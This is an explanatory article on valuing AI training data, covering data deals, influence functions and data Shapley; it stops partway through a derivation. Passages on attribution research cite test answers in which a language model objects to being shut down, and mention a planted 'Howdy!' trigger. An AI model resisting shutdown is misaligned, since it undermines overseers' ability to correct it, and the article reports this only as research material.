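# Valuing AI training data, and whether secret data deals hinder accountability

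## What does it mean to value training data?

Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which an AI model learns. Valuing it means estimating how much a document, dataset or supplier contributed to the finished model, and sometimes converting that estimate into money. The subject had little practical importance while developers took most of their material from the open web without paying, but they now also buy some of it. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) documented deals worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and noted that most data transactions stay private. Publishers would like to know what their archives are worth to a developer, while regulators and courts are interested in the more basic question of what data went into the models.

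### How a language model learns from data

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, and each has its own number. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates training with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. Given "There are few", the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, and Austen's next word is "people". The loss measures how badly the model did. In the usual form it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61 and a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11. Software then computes the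 gradient, a list that gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly. Each parameter takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The developer repeats this step on successive batches of text, for trillions of tokens. Each document changes billions of parameters by tiny amounts, and later documents change them again. The finished weights contain no record of which text changed which parameter, so anyone who wants to know what a document contributed has to reconstruct it.

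Developers train models in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses enormous and varied datasets and gives the model its general command of language and facts. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main techniques: further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards may come from automatic checks on mathematics or code, or from preference data, meaning judgements by people or models about which of several answers is best. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but according to the same report it accounts for a growing share of recent capability gains, so the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its effect.

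Companies also train models that other companies built. The U.S. Copyright Office recounts that after Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models. Perplexity and Nvidia presumably also received whatever a supplier's text had contributed to Llama 3, though they had no contract with that supplier.

### Where the data comes from

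Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It lists public datasets, licensed data, private datasets from other third parties, web pages from the company's own crawler, user data, synthetic data and physical texts.

Scraped data, which automated programs copy from websites, has long made up most of the data used in pretraining. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free repository of more than 250 billion web pages. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, scraped collections made up 82 per cent of the training mix, by weight, of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. Some developers have also used pirate libraries. One public dataset, the Pile, included 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

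Developers get licensed data through data deals, contracts that give them access to material for training, retrieval or both. Retrieval means looking up a supplier's content while answering a question, which does not change the model's parameters. An AI company can therefore pay a publisher for something that has little to do with training. Developers also commission material that does not exist yet. The firm Mercor, for example, connects them with subject experts who produce specialised data. User data comes from people's use of a product. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions when users allow it or send feedback.

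Synthetic data is generated by models, but it usually has an indirect human supplier. For Arcee's model Trinity Large, the curation firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) attributes about 6.5 trillion of them to rephrased web text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes an entire training corpus that its makers generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The volunteers who wrote those articles contributed to the corpus even if none of their sentences appear in it.

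In practice, these categories overlap. About 70 per cent of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the model Motif 3 came from the existing Nemotron collections, according to the technical report *Motif 3* (2026). A single web page might pass through a public crawl, a filtered dataset and a rephrasing model before a second developer reuses the result. Cleaning can remove the names of authors and owners. Each step makes it harder to maintain the page's provenance, which is the record of where the data came from, who made it, on what terms a developer obtained it and how it changed.

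### Four meanings of "value"

People who argue about the value of data often have different quantities in mind. At least four are in use:

- Causal contribution to one output: how far a particular answer would have differed if the developer had left the data out.
- Marginal contribution to performance: how much the model improves, on some chosen measure, when the developer adds the data to everything else in the corpus.
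- Market price: what a buyer pays for access.
- The share its maker deserves: what a developer owes, morally or legally, to the people who wrote, drew or recorded the material.

Machine-learning researchers usually mean marginal contribution. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, define the value of an example through the change in utility when it joins or leaves the training set. The utility function, v, is whatever measure of performance or behaviour someone has chosen. In the simplest version, the leave-one-out effect, a researcher removes the source x from the full training set D, trains again and takes the difference:

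v(D) − v(D without x)

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats the Shapley value as the formal definition of data value. The Shapley value averages these differences over all the orders in which suppliers could have joined. Either way, the number depends on the choice of v and on what else is in D.

Suppose one archive holds 20,000 case reports on a rare disease, published nowhere else, and another holds twenty years of a national newspaper whose stories other sites have reprinted and summarised. If a user asks how to treat the disease, the case reports may account for nearly all of what is useful in the answer, and the newspaper for none of it. Dropping either archive would probably change a model's score on a broad test of general knowledge very little, because the test doesn't cover the disease and the news survives in the copies. On a medical test, the same case reports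 become valuable. The newspaper could well sell for a higher price, though, since many developers want a famous newspaper and few will bid for data on one disease. In judging what the makers deserve, it matters that the newspaper's reporters did the work that everyone else copied, even though the copying pushes their marginal contribution towards zero.

An experiment with real archives gave similar results. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on an educational web corpus, with and without the sites whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away. The average score across ten general benchmarks was 42.5 with everything included, 42.8 without the opted-out sites, and 42.6 after the team also removed 1,158 news publishers. Restoring the opted-out medical sites late in a run of 1.7 trillion tokens had a larger effect,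 raising the score from 61.4 to 63.0 on a test of biomedical research questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of health and science facts. The news archives did help slightly with narrower questions. On a quiz about *New York Times* articles, the model trained on everything scored 28.9 per cent, against 27.3 per cent for the model without news.

The models and the differences between them are small. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the same medical material raised one of the two medical scores by 0.6 points and slightly lowered the other, so the evidence for a medical gain is tentative. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and the news result makes it doubtful that general benchmark scores explain that price. However, an experiment at this scale cannot show what News Corp's archive did for OpenAI's far larger models. A buyer may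 be paying for current articles to retrieve, for exclusivity or to avoid a lawsuit.

The deserved share is the hardest of the four to determine because no experiment measures it. Choe and colleagues present data valuation as a possible answer to the complaint that the people behind training data go uncredited. That answer assumes that people deserve reward in proportion to their marginal contribution. Such a rule has some merit because it pays people to produce what the corpus lacks, but it pays almost nothing to a reporter whose scoop everyone reprinted, and it ignores consent. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026), which proposes its own valuation method, cautions that using such scores for pricing without human oversight may mislead. Current deals follow neither principle very closely. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the original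 creators, and the rest paid intermediaries such as publishers and platforms.

### Why data is an unusual good

The price of data differs from its contribution partly because data is nonrival, meaning that one developer can use an archive without depleting it for the next. The owner can therefore license it many times. Its commercial value can still fall as more developers get access, because a buyer gains less of an advantage from material that competitors also have, so exclusive access costs more.

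The value of an archive also depends on what the buyer already holds. Fan and colleagues searched their corpus for documents that shared a run of fifty words or word-pieces with *New York Times* pages. Such documents made up 0.354 per cent of the full corpus and still made up 0.267 per cent after the team removed the opted-out sites, largely because other sites had republished the articles. A developer that declines to license a newspaper may therefore already have much of its content.

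Data is also difficult to show to a buyer before a sale. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and once he has it he no longer needs to pay. The problem is worse with data, since a buyer who inspects a file can keep a perfect copy. Leppälä, in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replies that a buyer can often know in advance whether information is relevant, so the real uncertainty is whether the seller can obtain it and will disclose it reliably. That seems right about the case reports, whose relevance to a medical model is clear from a one-line description, but it helps less with redundancy. Whether an archive adds anything depends on the rest of the buyer's corpus, which the seller cannot see and the buyer has good reason to keep secret.

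Tiedrich, Drexl and Kim (2022), in *Preliminary Report on Data and AI Model Licensing*, observed that the value of data often emerges only through later processing and analysis, so neither the buyer nor the seller may know it while they negotiate. They added that third parties may hold rights in the material that the buyer, and sometimes the seller, does not know about. Inspecting the files would not reveal those rights.

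### Accountability, and the records it needs

Accountability here means that a named party, such as a supplier, a regulator, a court or a user, can both learn what a developer did and act on it. A novelist who finds her book in a training set can do nothing about it if she has no legal claim, and a court can use its powers only on conduct that somebody can prove. At present, it is hard to learn what developers did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed. Anthropic's summary confirms that it has agreements for commercially licensed datasets and that these contain text and images, but it does not name any suppliers.

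This raises two questions. The first is whether influence functions (which estimate leave-one-out effects from gradients, without retraining), Shapley values and related methods can credibly estimate what a dataset contributed to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The second is whether confidential data deals hinder scrutiny of where training data came from and how models acquire their values, the stable preferences and priorities that show in what a model recommends, refuses and does.

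Valuing training data and holding developers accountable for it both depend on access to records of what was used. Choe and colleagues point out that fair valuation with influence functions needs the gradients of all the training data, and that computing them costs about as much as one full pass of training, often more than a million dollars for a large language model. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle than cost for outsiders, who don't have the training data and usually don't have the model's weights. Economists face the same problem. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that an ideal study of data's contribution would start from the datasets each firm trains on, along with model performance and revenue, but that no such information is public. Safety researchers want similar access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracing behaviour to specific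 training examples so that overseers can study how harmful tendencies emerge.

Contracts contain only some of the information these people need. A fully public data deal would show what a developer bought and on what terms. The developer's own training records show whether it then trained on the material, how often and at which stage, and it can keep those records secret even without a confidentiality clause.

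## How do influence functions estimate a document's effect on a model?

Measuring leave-one-out effects directly would take a new training run for every document in the corpus. Influence functions instead estimate these effects with a calculation on the finished model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of how far single observations can distort a result. Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning in 2017.

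### The derivation

Let θ stand for the list of all the model's parameters and L(x, θ) for the loss on an example x. Training looks for the θ that gives the lowest average loss, J(θ), over the N training examples. Each example contributes 1/N of that average. Now take one document, z, and reduce its weight by a small amount ε. Training would then look for the lowest point of a slightly different function:

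J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

At the lowest point of a smooth function the gradient, written ∇, is zero. Before the change this meant ∇J(θ) = 0. After it, the parameters have to satisfy

∇J(θ) = ε ∇L(z, θ)

The next step is to find how far θ must move to satisfy the new condition. If the parameters move by a small amount Δθ, the gradient of the average loss changes by H Δθ. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that records how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. Setting H Δθ equal to the right-hand side and solving gives

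Δθ ≈ ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Finally, the movement of the parameters changes the loss on a query, q, such as a prompt together with a particular answer. Multiplying Δθ by the query's own gradient gives the size of that change. Removing the document altogether means taking away its full weight, so ε = 1/N:

change in loss on q ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

A positive result means removing the document would raise the loss on the query, so it had helped the model give that answer. Some papers consider adding a second copy of the document instead, which reverses the sign.

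The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ), points in the direction that increases the document's loss fastest. Training on the document keeps the parameters from moving that way, and removing it lets them. The query gradient, ∇L(q, θ), shows which parameters the answer depends on. If the two gradients involve separate parameters, and the Hessian doesn't link those parameters, the influence is zero.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the corpus constrains each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, the average loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and a document has a gradient of 1 along both. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives a movement (before the factor 1/N) of 0.1 in the first parameter and 10 in the second, because the other documents constrain the second much less. The document therefore has a hundred times as much influence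 on a query that depends on the second parameter as on one that depends on the first, although comparing gradients alone would score the two queries equally.

### A worked example

A simple example is a model with one parameter θ, fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 5. Without the 9, the mean is 3, so the true effect of removing it is to change θ by −2.

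The gradient of the loss on 9 is θ − 9 = −4. Each example has a curvature of 1, so the average curvature is also 1. With N = 3, the formula changes θ by (1/3) × 1 × (−4) = −1.33, so the estimate is θ = 3.67.

Suppose the query is the number 3. Its loss is ½ × 2² = 2 at θ = 5 and 0 after the true removal, a fall of 2. The query gradient is 5 − 3 = 2, so the formula gives an estimated change of (1/3) × 2 × 1 × (−4) = −2.67. The estimate has the right sign, since the 9 was making the model worse at predicting 3, but it overstates the fall by a third.

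The formula makes two errors that partly cancel. First, it underestimates how far θ moves. If w is the weight left on the 9, the fitted value is (6 + 9w)/(2 + w). Near full weight, θ falls by 1.33 per unit of weight removed, but this rate rises to 3 by the time the weight reaches zero, because θ is then averaged over less data. The formula uses the initial rate throughout, so it predicts a movement of 1.33 instead of 2. Second, it assumes the query's loss keeps its initial slope of 2, although the loss flattens out as θ approaches 3. With the correct movement of 2, the formula would have predicted a fall of 4 in the loss. With the underestimated movement, it predicts 2.67.

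The first error is unusually large in this example because one number makes up a third of the data. When a share f of the examples is removed, the predicted change in the mean is 1 − f times the true change. Removing a single document from a corpus of billions would cause almost no error of this kind, and removing an archive that made up 1 per cent of the corpus would cause an error of 1 per cent. Influence functions are much less accurate for neural networks than for a mean, and the larger errors have other causes.

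### What breaks in a large network

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, since otherwise ∇J(θ) = 0 does not hold. It also assumes that the Hessian has an inverse, which requires some curvature in every direction, and that the change is small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate.

Large networks routinely violate the first two assumptions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting. A network with more parameters than it needs also has many equally good solutions, connected by directions in which the loss is flat. The curvature in those directions is zero, and the formula can't divide by zero. In other directions, the loss may curve downwards at the stopping point, which would make the formula move the parameters the wrong way.

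Researchers adjust the formula in two ways. First, they replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, G, which treats the model's outputs as linear in the parameters and so never has negative curvature. Second, they add a small constant, λ, called the damping term, to the curvature in every direction. In the two-parameter example, damping of 0.1 would reduce the movement along the loosely held parameter from 10 to 5 and leave the other nearly unchanged. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier papers in setting λ to a tenth of the average curvature. This value is a convention, and a different one would give different scores, which would matter if payments depended on them.

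Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked what the patched formula measures. They trained a range of small models, deleted 20 random examples one at a time, retrained, and divided the gap between estimate and outcome into five parts. Inaccurate straight lines and inexact arithmetic contributed little. Most of the gap had three other causes:

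- Retraining from the beginning can end at a different solution from the one near the finished parameters.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to where they were.
- Retraining for longer continues to improve the fit to other examples, which has nothing to do with the deleted one.

They concluded that the formula is a good approximation to a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it directly, one starts from the finished model and adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the document, with penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data and for moving the parameters far. In one small image classifier, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with this quantity and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the damped Gauss–Newton formula is the exact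 influence for this quantity.

Whether the substitution matters depends on the use. Someone looking for mislabelled examples may prefer it, because it leaves out the incidental effects of training for longer. A publisher who wants to know what the model would have been without its archive is asking about a different training history, but the formula covers only models close to the existing one. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a large-scale reorganisation of the model's internal representations. If an archive mattered because it helped cause such a change early in training, its score could be far too low.

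### Making the formula affordable

An 8-billion-parameter model has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which nobody could store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore compute the product of the query gradient and the inverse Hessian once, without writing out the Hessian, then multiply the result by each document's gradient. Earlier methods approximated this product with an iterative procedure that could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models studied this way before 2023 were image models with 300 million parameters.

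Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters by using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of the signals entering the layer and the error signals coming back from its output. EK-FAC assumes that the two vary independently, so it can build the layer's curvature from two small tables, one for each kind of signal. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature table would have a trillion entries, while the two small tables have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the result by measuring the actual curvature along each of the million directions that the small tables pick out. The analyst fits the approximation only once per model. *Better Training Data Attribution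 via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) introduced ASTRA, a hybrid that uses EK-FAC to help the older iterative procedure reach an accurate answer in fewer steps.

EK-FAC doesn't reduce the other large computation, a pass over the whole corpus to compute the documents' gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts for this step. They either kept only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, or compressed the query gradients so that hundreds of queries could share one pass over the corpus.

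The word filter takes little compute, but it can hide the most interesting results. One query in Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language account of the same research, was an answer in which a model objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were otherwise irrelevant. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they dealt with survival and with humanlike emotions in AIs, in largely different words. Even with the second shortcut, the team could search only part of the pretraining corpus, and it counted influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, the type of layer that holds most of the parameters.

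Choe and colleagues developed a method called LoGra to reduce the computation that document gradients require. It compresses each layer's part of the gradient to a few thousand numbers and saves the results to disk. Later queries can then reuse them, much like a search for similar entries in a database. For a model of 8 billion parameters, the table of random numbers that turns a full gradient into a short one would take up 128 terabytes. LoGra's tables need only about one gigabyte because it compresses the incoming signals and the error signals separately before multiplying them.

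On Llama 3 8B and a billion tokens of web text, LoGra compared about 79,000 pairs of queries and documents per second on one A100 graphics processor, almost 6,500 times as many as EK-FAC's 12.2. That figure leaves out LoGra's initial pass, which computes and saves the gradients. At the reported 4,696 tokens per second, this pass would take about 59 hours, and scoring 256 queries would add less than two. EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours for the same queries, so LoGra would be about 185 times faster on the first batch, and its advantage would grow with each further batch.

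Choe and colleagues noticed that the raw scores often ranked odd documents with very large gradients at the top, whatever the query, so they divided each score by a measure of the document's influence on itself. The adjusted rankings are more sensible, but the scores no longer estimate how much the loss would change without the document. Anyone using the scores to divide a payment would have to choose between the raw and adjusted versions.

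Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used much more data. Their method, TrackStar, searched over 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model without sampling or filtering them first. It also normalises the gradients and corrects them for the state of the optimiser, the software that scales each parameter's steps during training. An ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a given fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's prediction. Some influential passages only strengthened the model's expectations about common names or types of relation. This complicates crediting sources, because a reference work could contain the exact fact in an answer and still receive less credit than pages that never mention it.

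LoRIF reduces storage further by keeping each compressed gradient as the product of two short lists of numbers. Li and colleagues ran it on Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and the 3.8 million examples from its supervised fine-tuning, a stage of post-training. For pretraining data, they tested it only on a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

Software accounts for some of the recent growth in scale. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that runs several existing methods, including EK-FAC. For each layer, the library uses whichever of two exact gradient representations takes fewer computing resources. It ran 3.2 times as fast on average as the best competing library, and was tested on models with up to 110 billion parameters.

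### Doing without the inverse Hessian

Other work from 2026 drops the inverse Hessian altogether. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution and Valuation* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces RISE, a method that considers only the output layer, the last set of weights before the model's predictions. The gradient there is the product of the model's prediction error and its final internal state. Both are available as soon as the model has processed the text, so RISE skips the compute-intensive backward calculation through the other layers. It compresses the error and the internal state and compares them across documents. Ran and colleagues justify using only the output layer by the size of its gradients. In a 32-billion-parameter model, its gradient energy was up to 27.8 times that of the average layer.

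However, a large gradient does not always mean a large influence, because curvature also matters. Grosse and colleagues included curvature and found that influence was, on average, spread about evenly over the layers they studied, with the most abstract connections concentrated in the middle layers. RISE may therefore work well for finding documents with a distinctive phrase, such as the "Howdy!" trigger planted in one of its tests, but less well for tracing a general attitude or skill.

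*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates the contribution of training examples without computing gradients with respect to the original model's parameters. It assigns the examples to many overlapping groups and, for each group, trains a small add-on that shifts the frozen model's predictions to fit that group better. It then records how each add-on changes the loss on a query. It works out the contribution of individual examples from these group results, much as a laboratory can identify a few infected people from pooled blood samples.

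Pooling works only if few of the samples are positive. In the largest setting, 1,000 groups covered about 11.4 million examples, and Dagli and colleagues assume that around 50 of those examples matter for a given query. Anthropic's account only partly supports this. It reports that a small fraction of the data carries most of the influence, but also that the influence is diffuse, and a small fraction of 11.4 million could be far more than 50. Dagli and colleagues also describe the add-ons as fitted to the responses of retrained models, but their procedure uses no retrained checkpoints. The add-ons approximate the effect of extra training on a group, which may differ from the effect of never training on it.

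Some of the qualitative results are hard to interpret. When a 7-billion-parameter model answered that it would "not be shut down", STRIDE's top match was advice to federal contractors about a US government shutdown. The match could be due to a single overlapping word or to the document's real but obscure effect on the model.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single set of finished parameters with averages over many nearby parameter values. The method samples small variations of the model and checks whether the loss on a document and the loss on a query rise and fall together. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, lowering θ slightly from 5 raises the loss on 9 and lowers the loss on the query, 3. Because the losses move in opposite directions, the 9 is harmful to that query, and finding this requires no inverse. The method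 has so far handled about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, and the paper lists how to choose the method's settings as an open problem.

### Following the path of training

All the methods above use the model from at or near the end of training, so they have difficulty accounting for the order in which it trained on its documents. That order can greatly change a document's effect. Suppose the one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 and trains on each number once, moving halfway towards it each time. It finishes at 3.625 if the order is 9, 2, 4, and at 5.75 if the order is 2, 4, 9. Without the 9 it would finish at 2.5 in both cases, so the 9 contributed 1.125 when it came first and 3.25 when it came last. The influence formula, applied to the finished models, gives 1.79 and 1.08, so it gets both sizes wrong and incorrectly ranks the 9's effect as larger when it came first.

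Unrolling, the alternative, follows the document's effect through every later step. When the 9 comes first, it moves θ by 4.5. Each later step halves that displacement, so 1.125 remains after two steps, which is exactly right. In a real network, each later step multiplies the displacement by a table that depends on the curvature at that step, so a direct calculation needs the parameters from every step between the document's appearance and the end of training. Saving them all takes too much storage for a large model.

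*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, a method that does this with less computation. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and assumes that gradients and curvature stay statistically constant within each one. The paper's experiments used six saved checkpoints instead of one for every step. Because the segments can match the stages of training, SOURCE can also estimate how a document from an early stage affects the model after a later stage has changed it, which the classical formula cannot do.

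*MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative through the entire training run, without SOURCE's approximation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that an algorithm called REPLAY made this feasible by obtaining the derivative for a given query with about as much computation as training the model. Each calculation gives an entry for every document, so an analyst can add up the entries for any archive to predict the effect of removing it. In published tests these predictions were nearly perfect. But each new query needs another calculation of that size, which is a reasonable expense for a small model and a very high one for a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

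SOURCE and MAGIC require more records than EK-FAC and LoGra, which need the finished weights and the documents. SOURCE needs checkpoints from the middle of training, and MAGIC needs enough information to retrace the training run. A developer that did not save those checkpoints could not apply SOURCE to models it had already trained.

| Method | Scale tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 52 billion parameters, part of the pretraining corpus | 11,300 GPU-hours for 256 queries on 1 billion tokens (8-billion-parameter model) |
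| LoGra | 8 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | About 60 GPU-hours for the same task, plus 3.5 terabytes of disk |
| TrackStar | 8 billion parameters, over 160 billion tokens | 11 minutes to index 5,000 documents (32-billion-parameter model) |
| LoRIF | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | 334 gibibytes of disk and under 4 minutes per 1,000 queries, after the gradient pass |
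| dattri-LLM | 110 billion parameters, 512 sequences | Four H200 processors |
| RISE | 32 billion parameters, about 1 million documents | 4 to 5 minutes to index 5,000 documents |
| STRIDE | 1.38 billion parameters, 18.2 billion tokens | 9.9 hours on one H100 processor |
| Bayesian influence functions | About 3 billion parameters, 50 million tokens | Repeated loss calculations over sampled parameters |
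| SOURCE | Models small enough to retrain at least 500 times | Gradients and curvature at six checkpoints |
| MAGIC | GPT-2, 124 million parameters, in Liu and colleagues' comparison | Roughly one training run per query |

The figures come from different hardware and tasks, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. The largest model and the largest corpus also belong to different experiments. Liu and colleagues' run on a 110-billion-parameter model covered 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. TrackStar covered about 600,000 times as much text, for a model about a fourteenth of the size.

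## How does data Shapley divide credit among suppliers?

Leave-one-out effects, which influence functions estimate, can mislead when suppliers offer similar material. If two archives contain the same news, a developer can drop either one without loss, so both score close to zero, even though dropping both would harm the model. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a rule for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids this problem because it is based on what each supplier adds to every possible group of other suppliers. Data Shapley applies this rule to training data.

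### The rule and its axioms

Let v(S) stand for the utility of a model trained on data from a group of suppliers S, and let n be the number of suppliers. The Shapley value of supplier i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of suppliers in it. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. A supplier's Shapley value is therefore what it adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

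Suppose A and B are news archives with nearly the same contents and C is a collection of code. Either archive alone gives the model a utility of 6, and both together still give 6. C adds 4 to any group, so all three give 10.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
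| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. The leave-one-out effects are 0, 0 and 4, which leaves 6 of the 10 units unassigned.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. For a data supplier they mean the following:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole improvement over a model without any of the suppliers' data. Nothing is left over for the developer to keep.
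- Symmetry: two suppliers who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Null player: a supplier whose data adds nothing to any group gets nothing, however much the data cost to produce.
- Linearity: if the utility is the sum of two test scores, each supplier's value is the sum of its values on the two tests. A supplier can see how much of its credit comes from coding questions and how much from medical ones.

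*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) argues that this uniqueness settles which attribution framework to use, and that influence functions lack a comparable foundation.

### When copying pays

Suppose A's owner submits a second copy of its archive under another company's name. There are now three interchangeable news archives, and whichever arrives first adds 6, so each is worth 2. A's owner collects 4 instead of 3 and B's owner gets 2 instead of 3, though the model is no better. With nine copies in all, A's owner would collect 5.4 and B's owner would get 0.6. Leave-one-out does not reward this trick, since every copy scores zero, but it lets anyone reduce C's score from 4 to zero by submitting a copy of C.

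An owner may also be able to raise its total without copying, by splitting its data among several companies. *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, by Lee, Liu and colleagues, calls this a "shell company attack". If half of A's archive is as useful as the whole, two companies with half each will collect 4 between them. The paper proposes a different value for groups of data that removes the gain from splitting.

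The advantage of splitting also disappears if the participants are documents and each owner receives the sum of its documents' values. Suppose A and B hold two documents each, and any one of the four provides the full value of 6. Each document is worth 1.5, so A's owner gets 3 however many companies it sets up. A's owner can still get more by copying. If it duplicates both of its documents, it holds four of the six and gets 4.

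Removing duplicates before the valuation deals with exact copies. The news then counts as one participant worth 6, but the Shapley value can no longer determine how the owners of A and B should split the 6. Showing who published first would require provenance records. Paraphrased copies are harder to catch, and a language model can produce them easily.

A marketplace could instead reduce each dataset's value according to how many others resemble it. If each similar dataset halves the value, A and B start with 1.5 each. After A's owner adds a copy, each of the three archives is worth 0.5, so that owner's total falls from 1.5 to 1. This discourages copying, but B's value also drops to 0.5, even though its owner copied nothing. The penalty also violates the efficiency axiom, because even before any copying the two owners receive only 3 of the 6 units that the news contributed.

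### Retraining on every subset

Ghorbani and Zou introduced data Shapley in 2019. In their version, v(S) is how well a model trained from scratch on S performs on held-out data. An exact calculation needs v for every group, because every group has weight in the formula. For n suppliers, this takes 2ⁿ − 1 training runs, which is 7 for three suppliers and more than a million for twenty.

Sampling reduces the number of training runs. The analyst draws orders of arrival at random, adds the suppliers one at a time, trains a model after each addition, and averages what each supplier added. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the example above, A adds 6 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, a standard deviation of 3, so 100 random orders give an estimate of A's value with a standard error of 0.3. A standard error of 0.03 would take 10,000 orders.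 Analysts can also stop partway through an order once the remaining suppliers hardly change the result. Even so, 100 orders of twenty suppliers could take nearly 2,000 training runs, which would be too expensive for a large language model.

Another way to reduce computation is to value the data for a simpler model. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (2023) trains a linear classifier on the language model's internal representations and samples within subsets of the data. The scores are useful only if data that helps the classifier also helps the language model.

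Wang and colleagues raise two objections to retraining besides the computation it requires. First, randomness in training, such as in the starting parameters, can make the values change considerably from one calculation to the next. Second, retraining measures what data contributes on average to a learning procedure. A supplier who wants a share of the revenue from one particular model needs to know what its data contributed to the single run that produced that model.

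### Dividing credit within one training run

Wang and colleagues' In-Run Data Shapley computes documents' values while the model trains. Each update t has its own utility Uₜ(S), which is how much the loss on some validation text would fall if the update used only the documents in S. Documents outside the batch are null players, so their value for that update is zero. The linearity axiom lets the analyst add up a document's values over all updates, and by the efficiency axiom the totals for all documents sum to the whole fall in validation loss.

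A batch of 16 documents still has 65,535 non-empty subsets, far too many to try at every update. But a single update changes the parameters very little, so a Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its slope near a given point, is fairly accurate:

Uₜ(S) ≈ η × Σ ∇ℓ(validation) · ∇ℓ(z), summed over the documents z in S

Here η is the step size and the dot multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. In this approximation a document adds the same amount whatever else is in S. Its average over all orders is therefore that same amount:

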